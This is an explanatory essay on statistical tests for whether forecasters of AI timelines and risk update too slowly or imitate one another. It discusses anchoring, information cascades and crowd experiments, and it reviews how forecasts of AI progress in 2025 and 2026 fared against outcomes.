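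A correlation of 0.1 between one day's change and the next is weak. If a forecast moved up or down by the same amount each day, it would repeat the previous day's direction 55 percent of the time instead of 50. After one fall, it would fall on each of the next 19 days only about once in 86,000 times. Momentum this weak can't explain long streaks like the one Alexander described, but a deadline easily can.

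Deadlines can also mislead the analyst. Out of 100 questions like the one about the ten-sided die, about 65 should end with a jump to 100 percent. If the analyst leaves out those final jumps because the questions have closed, the only changes left are falls, and coherent forecasters will seem to have drifted.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin built a second test on their rule, mentioned earlier, that a coherent person's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. To see why the rule holds, suppose her credence goes from p to q. Her movement is (q − p)², and her uncertainty falls by p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying gives

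(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

When her estimate is p, the factor 2p − 1 is a fixed number, and the average of q equals p by conservation of expected evidence. The right-hand side therefore averages zero. The same is true at every later step, so the rule holds for the whole series.

Now suppose she goes from 50 percent to 100 percent in five equal steps. Each step adds 0.1² = 0.01, so her total movement is 0.05. Her uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to zero, a drop five times as large as her movement. She looks like someone who took in strong news a little at a time.

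But a coherent forecaster can follow this path. Suppose each piece of news either raises her credence by ten points or refutes the claim. For her expected change to be zero, the chance of a rise must be 5/6 when she is at 50 percent, 6/7 at 60, 7/8 at 70, 8/9 at 80 and 9/10 at 90. Multiplying these gives her a 50 percent chance of climbing smoothly to 100, with a movement of 0.05. Otherwise she drops to zero at some point, and her movement averages 0.45. The overall average is 0.25, as the rule requires. One smooth path therefore doesn't prove a forecasting error, because we can't see the large drop that might have happened.

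Many smooth paths together can be evidence of a forecasting error. Suppose a forecaster answers 200 unrelated questions, starts each at 50 percent, and always moves to the right answer in five equal steps. Her total movement, the sum of her squared changes in probability, is 10, while a coherent forecaster would expect 50. Augenblick and Rabin show that a coherent forecaster's total has at least a 95 percent chance of lying between 14.6 and 85.4, whatever kind of evidence she receives. A total of 10 is therefore strong evidence that this forecaster underreacts. With only 20 questions, the same method gives no lower limit.

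These limits allow for the worst case. Augenblick and Rabin also offer a more sensitive version of the test, but even that version needs a lot of data. In one of their simulations, a forecaster gives each piece of evidence only 85 percent of the weight it should have. With 100 questions, the test detected the error 63 percent of the time, while a test for correlation between successive revisions detected it 14 percent of the time. With ten questions, the rates fell to 13 and 8 percent, not much higher than the roughly 5 percent of coherent forecasters that such tests wrongly flag.

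Augenblick and Rabin then applied their test to real forecasts:

| Source of the forecasts | Events | Movement compared with the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events | 291 | 20% too much |
| An algorithm giving each team's chances during baseball games | 11,753 | 7% too little |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches | 286,257 | 5% too much, or 1% without very small trades |

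The volunteers changed their minds too much. This seems to be a personal trait, since those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second.

People may overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If it holds for AI, people will react too much to a minor product release and too little to a breakthrough. Only the underreaction would produce a long drift in one direction.

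### Keeping score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time. She can be well calibrated and still update too slowly. Suppose she reaches 60 percent on 200 claims, up from 50 percent on half of them and down from 70 percent on the other half. If she updates too slowly, the claims whose estimates rose might come true 70 percent of the time, and those whose estimates fell 50 percent of the time. Overall, 60 percent of the claims come true, so her calibration looks perfect.

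To detect a forecasting error, an analyst has to score the rising estimates separately from the falling ones. This amounts to Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, with outcomes coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The analyst needs about 100 resolved questions in each group to distinguish a true rate of 70 percent from 60 percent with reasonable confidence.

A calibration check can also miss the opposite fault. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets everything except the latest piece of news. She is well calibrated because she interprets that piece correctly, but her credence keeps jumping around and she never learns anything. The baseball algorithm was also well calibrated, but it failed their test.

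Scores can also show whether people who revise in small steps are updating too slowly. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 515 people who answered 481 questions about world events, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. The average revision was 20 percentage points, but among superforecasters it was 11. People who made small revisions did better mostly because their first estimates were better and needed less correcting. Frequent revisers began with estimates no more accurate than other people's, but their final estimates were more accurate.

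Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Making the revisions 20 to 30 percent larger would have improved the final scores by only 0.3 percent, so as a group these forecasters were hardly slow to update. A series of small revisions is a poor reason to distrust a forecaster, especially on questions like these, where it is a reason to trust her more.

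### A Bayesian who is wrong every year

All these tests can go wrong when many forecasts depend on a single long trend. Farmer and colleagues offer the strongest defence of forecasters whose estimates keep moving in one direction. They point out that the usual tests assume forecasters already know how the world works and are waiting only for the latest news. Real forecasters have to learn how the world works while they follow the news, and learning about a slow trend can take decades.

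Suppose a forecaster predicts how many points AI systems will gain each year on some test. Her first guess is 10. Results vary a lot from year to year, so Bayes' rule tells her to give that guess as much weight as four years of data. After one year with a gain of 20, her next forecast is (4 × 10 + 20)/5, or 12. The table shows what happens if the gain is 20 points every year, and what happens if it is zero every year:

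| Year | Forecast if the gain is always 20 | Error | Forecast if the gain is always 0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 too low | 10 | 10 too high |
| 2 | 12 | 8 too low | 8 | 8 too high |
| 3 | 13.3 | 6.7 too low | 6.7 | 6.7 too high |
| 4 | 14.3 | 5.7 too low | 5.7 | 5.7 too high |
| 5 | 15 | 5 too low | 5 | 5 too high |

If the gain is 20 every year, the forecaster guesses too low five years in a row and revises upward each time. But at the start she thought a trend of zero was just as likely as a trend of 20, and if the trend had been zero, she would have revised downward by the same amounts. Each year she expected her next error to be zero on average. Her errors look predictable only to someone who knows which trend was real, and an analyst who looked only at her record would mistakenly call her slow to update.

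Farmer and colleagues show that this can happen on a realistic scale. Between 1981 and 2019, professional forecasters overestimated the US Treasury bill rate a year ahead by 0.7 percentage points on average, and their errors tended to repeat. Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who update by Bayes' rule and start in 1951 believing that most changes in interest rates soon reverse. That belief was reasonable at the time, since Britain's long-term rate had stayed below about 6 percent for more than two centuries. US rates then rose for three decades and fell for almost four. The simulated forecasters made much the same errors as the real ones.

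In a second experiment, Farmer and colleagues generated artificial interest rates with a known pattern. Simulated forecasters who began by expecting changes to fade too quickly seemed to underreact to news. Those who expected changes to last too long seemed to overreact, and those who began with the right pattern in mind did neither. The forecasters learned so slowly that, after almost 70 years, the first group's estimate of how long changes last was still well below the truth.

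These forecasters couldn't have done better by noticing their past errors, because their forecasts already made the best use of them. A pattern can be clear in past data without helping to improve the next forecast. Farmer and colleagues also cite Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), who added past revisions to a forecasting model and found that its new forecasts got worse.

Farmer and colleagues chose the 1951 beliefs that best reproduced the real errors, from a range they thought reasonable. This shows that rational people could have made these errors, but the real forecasters may still have been slow to update. Almost any drift would be rational given some starting belief, so this defence is only as strong as the reasons for holding that belief. Someone who in 2016 expected AI to keep improving at about its earlier pace probably had good reasons. By 2024 she had seen eight more years of progress,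 and if she had hardly changed her view, she would need much better ones.

### Can anyone run these tests on AI forecasts?

Measuring calibration requires known outcomes, and so does Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test. As long as anyone is alive to check, a question about human extinction can resolve only as "no", and only when its deadline passes. For most published estimates, the deadline is decades away.

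Augenblick and Rabin's test can be run without knowing outcomes, but it needs far more movement than the record contains. They advise against using the more sensitive version until total movement, the sum of the squared changes in the estimates, reaches at least 3. A five-point revision, such as Joe Carlsmith's from 5 percent to 10 percent, adds only 0.0025, so the analyst would need 1,200 revisions of that size.

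The test also gives a surprising result when a low estimate rises. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5 percent to 10, his uncertainty rose from 0.0475 to 0.09 because he had moved closer to 50 percent. The test counts this as excess movement, since his estimate changed without his becoming any surer. A forecaster who moved gradually from 5 percent to 40 over ten years would therefore seem to overreact by this test, though the correlation between her revisions might suggest that she updated too slowly.

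AI timelines are even harder to test this way. A credence has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much a coherent person can expect it to move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a quantity with no upper or lower limit, any sequence of mean values, however erratic, could be almost certain for some coherent forecaster. AGI can't arrive before today, so a coherent forecaster can't expect her mean date to keep swinging back and forth by decades. But it could arrive extremely late, so a long run of moves to earlier dates can still be almost certain. Her mean date could fall by a year at a time from 2060 to 2040 if each step were balanced by a tiny chance of learning that AGI is thousands of years away. An analyst can rule this out only if the forecaster also publishes how wide her distribution is. Most people publish a median, which even a coherent forecaster can expect to move.

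The remaining test is the correlation between successive revisions, which can at least be computed. AI Impacts' published medians for "extremely bad" outcomes were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so both revisions are zero. Eli Lifland's record is one of the longest for any individual. If we ignore changes of milestone, his median date for AGI moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier again by April 2026. Five of the seven moves after the first went in the same direction as the move before. If a fair coin decided each direction, there would be five or more such repeats 23 percent of the time, so even this record doesn't establish momentum.

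Adding more people helps less than one might expect, because they all follow the same news. If 100 forecasters who had nothing in common all moved their dates earlier in the same month, that would be remarkable. If they all read the same announcement, it is close to one observation. Suppose any two forecasters' revisions have a correlation of 0.9. The average of 100 revisions is then about as informative as

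100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9) = 1.1

independent revisions, and a thousand more forecasters would hardly change this. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for the same problem in their own data. They had 593,218 estimates from the volunteers, but these concerned only 291 events, so they didn't treat the estimates as independent.

The researchers, Metaculus users and professional forecasters who moved their forecasts to earlier dates after 2022 were mostly reacting to one development, the rapid improvement of large AI models. Their drift resembles the left half of the forecaster's table, repeated by many people. To learn whether these forecasters are generally slow to update, an analyst would need their forecasts about many unrelated technologies, including some that progressed less than they expected.

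### How much should a steady drift count?

A drift can still be weak evidence of slow updating. In the discussion of Lewis's essay, one commenter guessed that the kind of predictable updating people see on Metaculus is about twice as likely if its users are slow as if they update correctly. He admitted that the figure was made up, but it is useful for showing what weak evidence does. By Bayes' rule, it doubles the odds that the users are slow:

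| Credence that they are slow, before seeing the drift | After seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |

Telling the two apart depends mostly on the starting credence that a forecaster updates too slowly, which should reflect how often people do so elsewhere. Nordhaus found slow updating in 50 of 51 tests, which supports a high starting credence for economic forecasters. The volunteers moved their forecasts 20 percent too much, which supports a lower one for people who forecast world events.

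If each drift doubles the odds of a forecasting error, ten drifts on unrelated questions would multiply those odds by 1,024, raising the probability from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Ten forecasters drifting together on AI would multiply the odds by little more than two. The likelihood ratio for AI may also be lower than two, because a coherent forecaster learning about one long trend will often drift as well.

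Conservation of expected evidence applies to this judgment too. If a steady drift would make someone more confident that forecasters are slow, the absence of one must make her less confident. Suppose 60 percent of slow forecasters and 30 percent of coherent ones would show a drift over a given period, again a ratio of two to one, while 40 percent and 70 percent would not. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that forecasters are slow should then move to 67 percent if she sees a drift and to 36 percent if she doesn't. Many AI forecasters moved their estimates to earlier dates until early 2025, then to later ones for most of that year. If we count the first period as a drift and the second as the absence of one, and treat the two as independent, she should end at 53 percent, close to where she started.

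## Do forecasters move together because they watch each other?

Suppose three forecasters all raise their p(doom) from 10 to 20 percent in the same month. They may have read the same report and each found it alarming. Or only one of them may have read it, and the others revised because they trust her judgment. That is reasonable, since her revision is evidence about what the report contains. They may all have started from the crowd estimate shown on a website and adjusted it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Or two of them may have privately held a 20 percent estimate for years and not said so until others gave similar estimates, as some of the AI company employees who gave figures in September 2026 may have done.

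Shared news, learning from colleagues, fear of standing out, and anchoring all look the same on a chart, but only anchoring necessarily violates conservation of expected evidence. Forecasters who read the news or learn from a colleague have new information, while those who are afraid to stand out change the probability they state but not their credence.

### How anchoring creates momentum

Suppose new evidence justifies raising an estimate from 10 percent to 30. Each member of a crowd gives four-fifths of the weight to the number on the screen and one-fifth to her own reading of the evidence. In the first month they report 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14 percent. The screen now displays 14, and they repeat the calculation from there:

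| Month | Crowd's estimate | Change | Gap still to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | 20 points |
| 1 | 14% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 17.2% | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 28.6% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The crowd mistakenly treats the displayed 10 percent as a second opinion on the evidence, although that figure dates from before the evidence appeared. An outsider can use this to predict the remaining rise without knowing anything about AI. Each change is 80 percent of the one before, so all the later changes add up to four times the latest one. After the estimate rises 3.2 points to 17.2 percent, the outsider can expect it to rise another 12.8 points, to 30 percent.

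If fresh news arrives at random every month, the correlation between one monthly change and the next in such a crowd is 0.8, which is one minus the 20 percent of the gap that it closes each month. Popular Metaculus questions show slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. That would fit a crowd that closes 90 percent of the gap in a day, though random noise in the daily figures could lower the correlation and make a slower crowd look this fast.

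Forecasters who read the same news at different times can produce exactly this path without watching each other. If each month a fifth of those who haven't yet revised go straight from 10 percent to 30 percent, the crowd's average matches the table. No test on the averages alone can then distinguish this inattention from anchoring.

Metaculus has features that work against both problems. According to its FAQ, the site hides the community forecast when a question opens, so that early forecasts don't bias later ones, and users can choose to keep it hidden. The community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. By default, the site also withdraws a forecast that the forecaster hasn't confirmed for 10 percent of the question's lifetime, but on a question that stays open for thirty years, this still lets a forecast stand untouched for three years.

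### Information cascades

People who reason correctly sometimes still copy each other. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Suppose everyone starts out 51 percent sure that A is better, and each person has a private tip that is right 60 percent of the time. Each person can see which restaurants earlier people chose, but not the tips those people had.

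1. The first person's tip favors A. She is now 61 percent confident in A and goes there.
2. The second person's tip favors B. He infers the first person's tip from her choice, and the two tips cancel out. He is back at 51 percent, so he also goes to A.
3. The third person's tip favors B. She knows that the second person would have chosen A whatever his tip, so his choice tells her nothing. She is in the position he was in, and she goes to A.

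Everyone after her does the same. If the first tip favored A and the next nine favored B, all ten people go to A, although pooling their tips would make them 96 percent confident in B. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process in a paper on fads and fashions and called it an informational cascade.

A cascade can leave a group stuck on a wrong answer, but it doesn't make anyone's credence drift predictably, so nobody in the queue violates conservation of expected evidence. A cascade also depends on people revealing very little. If each person announced her probability that A is better, she would reveal her tip, and the queue would hear 61 percent, then 51, 41 and 32, and by the tenth person 4 percent.

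Forecasters who publish exact probabilities are fairly safe from cascades. The risk is greater when others can see only that someone claims "short timelines", has signed an open letter or has taken a job in AI safety. Rounding can have a similar effect, since private information that shifts an estimate by two percentage points often won't show if everyone rounds to the nearest ten.

Cascades also break easily, because everyone in them is relying on the first person's tip. A restaurant critic whose tips are right 70 percent of the time would go to B if his tip favored it, and the people behind him would then have reason to reconsider. So the reversals in AI timelines in 2025 and 2026 don't prove that forecasters were thinking independently before then.

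### What happens when people see each other's estimates?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities recorded in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on another two, and no information about others' answers on the other two.

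Students' estimates moved much closer together when they saw other people's answers, but the groups' combined estimates became hardly any more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and these students became more confident than those who hadn't seen other people's answers.

An identity that holds for any set of estimates shows how this can happen:

average individual error = error of the group's average + spread,

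where each term is an average of squared distances. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their average is 8, so the group's error is 2² = 4. Each guess is 4 away from the average, so the spread is 16, and the average individual error is 20. The two then see each other's guesses and move to 7 and 9. The group's average is still 8 and its error is still 4, but the average individual error has dropped to 5. Each of them was right to move, on average. But someone who consults them now finds two experts who nearly agree, and the truth is no longer between their answers.

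Farrell objected, in a published comment, that the students' own estimates had improved, and that they earned more and had some reason to be more confident. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accept that individual errors fell, as they must under the identity when the spread shrinks and the group's error doesn't change. But they point out that the students stated their confidence before learning what they had earned. They worry that an outsider may mistake agreement for accuracy.

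Another weakness is that some of the students saw a distorted average. A few wild guesses had pushed the average first answer to the murder question up to 838, when the truth was 198 and the median guess was 170. Lorenz and colleagues concede in a footnote that the groups' error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Most guesses were too low, so an average that was much too high pulled them in the right direction. On other questions, a distorted average might have pulled guesses further from the truth.

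Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people need to hear each other's reasons as well as their numbers to improve their estimates. They had students at the University of Pennsylvania answer 16 questions, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and answer again. Second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion didn't improve significantly on any of them.

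This is good evidence that discussion helps individuals, but it doesn't refute Lorenz and colleagues. Gürçay and colleagues scored each student's own answer, and those scores can improve just because the answers converge, for example from 4 and 12 to 7 and 9.

Whether social influence makes a group more accurate seems to depend on the group's first estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that there is no general answer to whether influence helps or harms. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich experiment. Groups were more likely to improve when their first estimates had a long right tail, because influence can pull down a few very large guesses that would otherwise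 dominate the average.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a long tail of very late dates. In the AI Impacts survey, a few enormous answers pushed the mean wait for full automation far above the median. Discussion might therefore improve forecasts of dates more than forecasts of probabilities, which can't exceed 100 percent. But enormous guesses have little effect on a median, so a platform that reports the median has less to gain from discussion.

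### Hiding the crowd from itself

A larger test used real forecasts from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others predict companies' quarterly earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) had the site hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users. They then paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by another user who could see everyone's forecasts.

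The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report odds of less than one in 10,000 that this was luck. A coin-toss calculation gives about one in 50, which is still fairly strong evidence. People who could see the crowd gave less weight to their own knowledge, so the average left out some of that knowledge.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, users made a blind forecast and could then revise it immediately. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But the differences were often tiny. For Apple, the blind average was off by 7.44 cents a share and the revised average by 7.45.

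Estimize began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Its average forecast had beaten Wall Street's 56.67 percent of the time before the experiments, and beat it 64.11 percent of the time in the following year. Other changes might have contributed to the improvement, but the comparison uses the same companies, and the improvement remains when Da and Huang compare averages of similar numbers of forecasts.

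Da and Huang also found that users tended to follow a few influential members, who were no more accurate than anyone else. When those members made a mistake early, it tended to remain in the final average.

People can make their own forecasts more accurate by looking at what others think, but a group that wants a good average should have its members answer before they look. Someone forecasting AI risk who defers to better-informed colleagues may improve her own forecast and still make the group's average worse.

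### Forecasters who say they deferred

Some AI forecasters say that other people's views influenced their forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's record of his forecasts, Eli Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

Whether he was right to raise his estimate depends on what he learned from them. If they told him about results he hadn't seen, or turned out to be better informed than he had assumed, he had new evidence. But he had known for years that many people in AI expected AGI soon, and in 2021 he had deliberately discounted their views. Hearing the same opinion more often is not new evidence. If he could have foreseen in January 2024 that spending six months with them would, on average, raise his probability of AGI by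 2036, he should have raised it then.

The possible error is small compared with his overall change. His median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, and this step accounts for three of those years. For most of the other steps, he cites evidence such as AI's scores on particular tests. His explanations may still understate imitation, because people often don't notice when they anchor on a number.

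When Daniel Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt on how fast AI's speedup of programmers is growing, the simple version of his method put the Automated Coder about six months later. Few forecasters shared his early dates when he reached them in 2020 and 2021, so he was not following a crowd then.

This kind of deference can be sensible. Suppose one researcher estimates that the speedup doubles every 3.5 months and another estimates every 6.5, from separate and equally good evidence. Both should move to five months. They would be wrong to then treat each other's revised estimate as further confirmation and become more confident. An outsider can make the same error by counting the two revised estimates as independent evidence for five months. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers today also draws partly on a private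 estimate by Greenblatt. If the two men's forecasts agree, some of that agreement comes from their shared use of Greenblatt's estimate.

These admissions show that AI forecasters influence one another, in both directions, but not that the influence makes their forecasts worse. Because of this influence, ten forecasters who talk to each other provide less evidence than ten who don't.

### Language models that see the human forecast

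Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without showing it the crowd's forecast, which they can't do with a person who remembers her first answer. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news item to compare how far each model changed its forecast after seeing the news with how far the human crowd had moved. The models often changed their forecasts too little or in the wrong direction. Across the main tests, they matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) between 21 and 35 percent of the time.

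Yuan and colleagues also added the human crowd's current forecast to the prompt and found no measurable improvement. When they asked the largest model which way the forecast should move, it matched the crowd 48.7 percent of the time with that forecast in the prompt and 49.2 percent of the time without it.

This doesn't show that language models are immune to anchoring. Yuan and colleagues measured whether the models moved in the same direction as the crowd, not whether their answers moved closer to the number in the prompt. They also tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best. Because they used the crowd's movement as the standard, a model that reacted correctly to news would score lower whenever the crowd was slow to react.

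### How could anyone detect imitation?

An experiment can separate the four causes by changing what forecasters see or who sees their answers. Suppose a platform did this with randomly chosen users just after a major AI announcement:

| Cause of the shared movement | If it hides other people's forecasts | If it shows a crowd forecast labeled as out of date | If it makes answers anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
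| Shared news | They still move together | No effect | No effect |
| Reasonable learning | They spread out and become less accurate individually | No effect | No effect |
| Anchoring | They go straight to 30 percent | It pulls their answers towards it | No effect |
| Fear of standing out | They spread out | Little effect | They spread out |

Of these, the outdated forecast best separates anchoring from learning, because a reasonable person has nothing to learn from a number that predates the news.

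A platform that didn't want to hide its forecast for long could reveal it to different groups in different weeks. If each group's answers shifted just after that group saw the forecast, the forecast was probably the cause, but if all the groups shifted in the same week, they were probably reacting to news.

Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question is new, so it already collects some independent forecasts. These are little help with AGI, because the community forecast was visible during most of the movement in AGI forecasts since 2020. The site could open a fresh copy of the question, hide the community forecast for a month and compare the answers with those on the original. A gap might also reflect who chose to answer each version, so the site should ideally assign people to the two versions at random.

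The AI Impacts surveys come closest to such a test. The questionnaire doesn't show researchers a crowd forecast, yet their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Anchoring on a displayed number can't explain that. Shared news is the most likely main cause, since the researchers had all seen ChatGPT by then, but they had also spent a year talking to each other about it.

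## What went wrong in the forecasts that AI progress overtook?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction yet, but many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026 now have outcomes. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to expect progress too soon, and they weren't far off. Someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to 18 would have done well.

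Todd made some of his forecasts in August 2025 for the project that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. These are the main results he reports:

| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
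| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters, including Todd: not large yet | Not large yet |

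Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most, but he still didn't expect a score like 94 percent until about 2030. Only his forecast that the AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Some well-known forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, and four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions it can find, so its list provides little evidence about typical forecasters.

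A review by Epoch AI complicates Todd's conclusion. It covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who made forecasts about 2025 for the website AI Digest. Their median forecast for the math test FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were too low for tests of hacking (62 percent forecast, 82 actual) and computer use (60 forecast, 72.6 actual), but too high for a test of fixing software (88 forecast, 80.9 actual). They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

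The FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on when people made them. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates people who answered before OpenAI reported results for its model o3 from those who answered afterwards. By the end of 2024, o3's score of 24 percent had already passed the first group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The second group gave much higher forecasts.

The worst miss in Epoch AI's review was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated figure in the survey rather than from forecasters' views of AI. The survey gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure that was months old, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the correct starting point gives almost $22 billion. Forecasters could have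 removed that part of the error by checking the figure, but few people could have known that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament. It found that users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. This makes it unlikely that forecasters underestimate AI in general. It is more plausible that they tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks, though the 421 forecasters mostly avoided doing so.

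### A famous problem, 28 years early

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey hadn't expected a result of that kind until about 2054.

A median date leaves half the probability for earlier years, so a gap of 28 years does not by itself prove that a forecast was bad. With a constant hazard rate, a median of 2054 implies about a 4 percent chance by September 2026. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. The experts on the forecasting panel gave a median of 60 percent by 2040, for a question that also counted AI giving substantial help. At a constant rate, that implies about 7 percent for the first fifteen months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave only 30 percent by 2040.

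Events with a 4 or 7 percent chance sometimes happen, so a single solution would be weak evidence against these forecasts. But Todd points out that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecasters had misjudged AI's mathematical ability in general. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and its ability to come up with new ideas.

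This error was mostly visible only afterwards, because little evidence about the size of that gap existed in 2025. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, which made a low estimate reasonable. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One correct prediction among so many doesn't show that the other forecasters had ignored good evidence.

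Forecasts of the same event can also differ because they use different criteria for whether it has happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in mid-2026, from just 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, so AI can solve a problem well before the question resolves.

### Halfway between two trends

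Todd says his forecasts of AI progress were too slow because he often predicted a rate about halfway between two possibilities. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last or whether progress would fall back to its earlier rate.

Suppose a test score will reach 20 percent if the old trend holds and 60 percent if the new, faster trend does, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. Her average is 40 percent. She knows this forecast will miss by 20 points either way, but no other single number has a smaller expected squared error. If she makes the same forecast for ten tests and the faster trend continues, she will be too low on all ten. All ten misses come from the same uncertainty about which trend would hold, rather than from a habit of guessing low, much as the Bayesian is wrong every year while learning a long trend.

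Her mistake would be to give a range around 40 that left out both 20 and 60. Todd gave ranges with his forecasts for the panel. Three outcomes fell inside those ranges or seem likely to, and two were far above them.

A halfway forecast also becomes harder to defend as results come in. If each quarter's results are twice as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one, a forecaster who starts at even odds should be 94 percent confident in the fast trend after a year. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate after that.

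Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar forecast she made in January 2026. The best model on METR's tests then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. The trend since 2019 implied that this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

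Cotra's January forecast was reasonable given what other people believed. The doubling time of 5.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland then assumed would have taken the length from five hours to about 26. The new estimate was also very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra was persuaded by something she couldn't have known in January, which was that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Her forecasts for 2025 came third out of the 421 that Epoch AI reviewed, although the "again" in her title suggests a habit of such errors.

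### Adding instead of multiplying

Todd's second reason is that he misread progress on a logarithmic scale. If a score rose from 2 percent to 4 in some period, he had tended to expect a score of 10 percent to rise to 12 in a period of the same length. AI was progressing by steady doubling, which would take the score to 20.

Scores stop at 100 percent, but the odds of a correct answer can keep doubling, so odds are a better scale for high scores. In AI Digest's survey, FrontierMath's starting score was 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. A year later it was 40.7 percent, or odds of about 0.69 to 1, so the odds had grown about 34-fold. Adding the same number of points again would give 79 percent by the end of 2026, while multiplying the odds by 34 again would give 96 percent. The actual score reached 94 percent in September.

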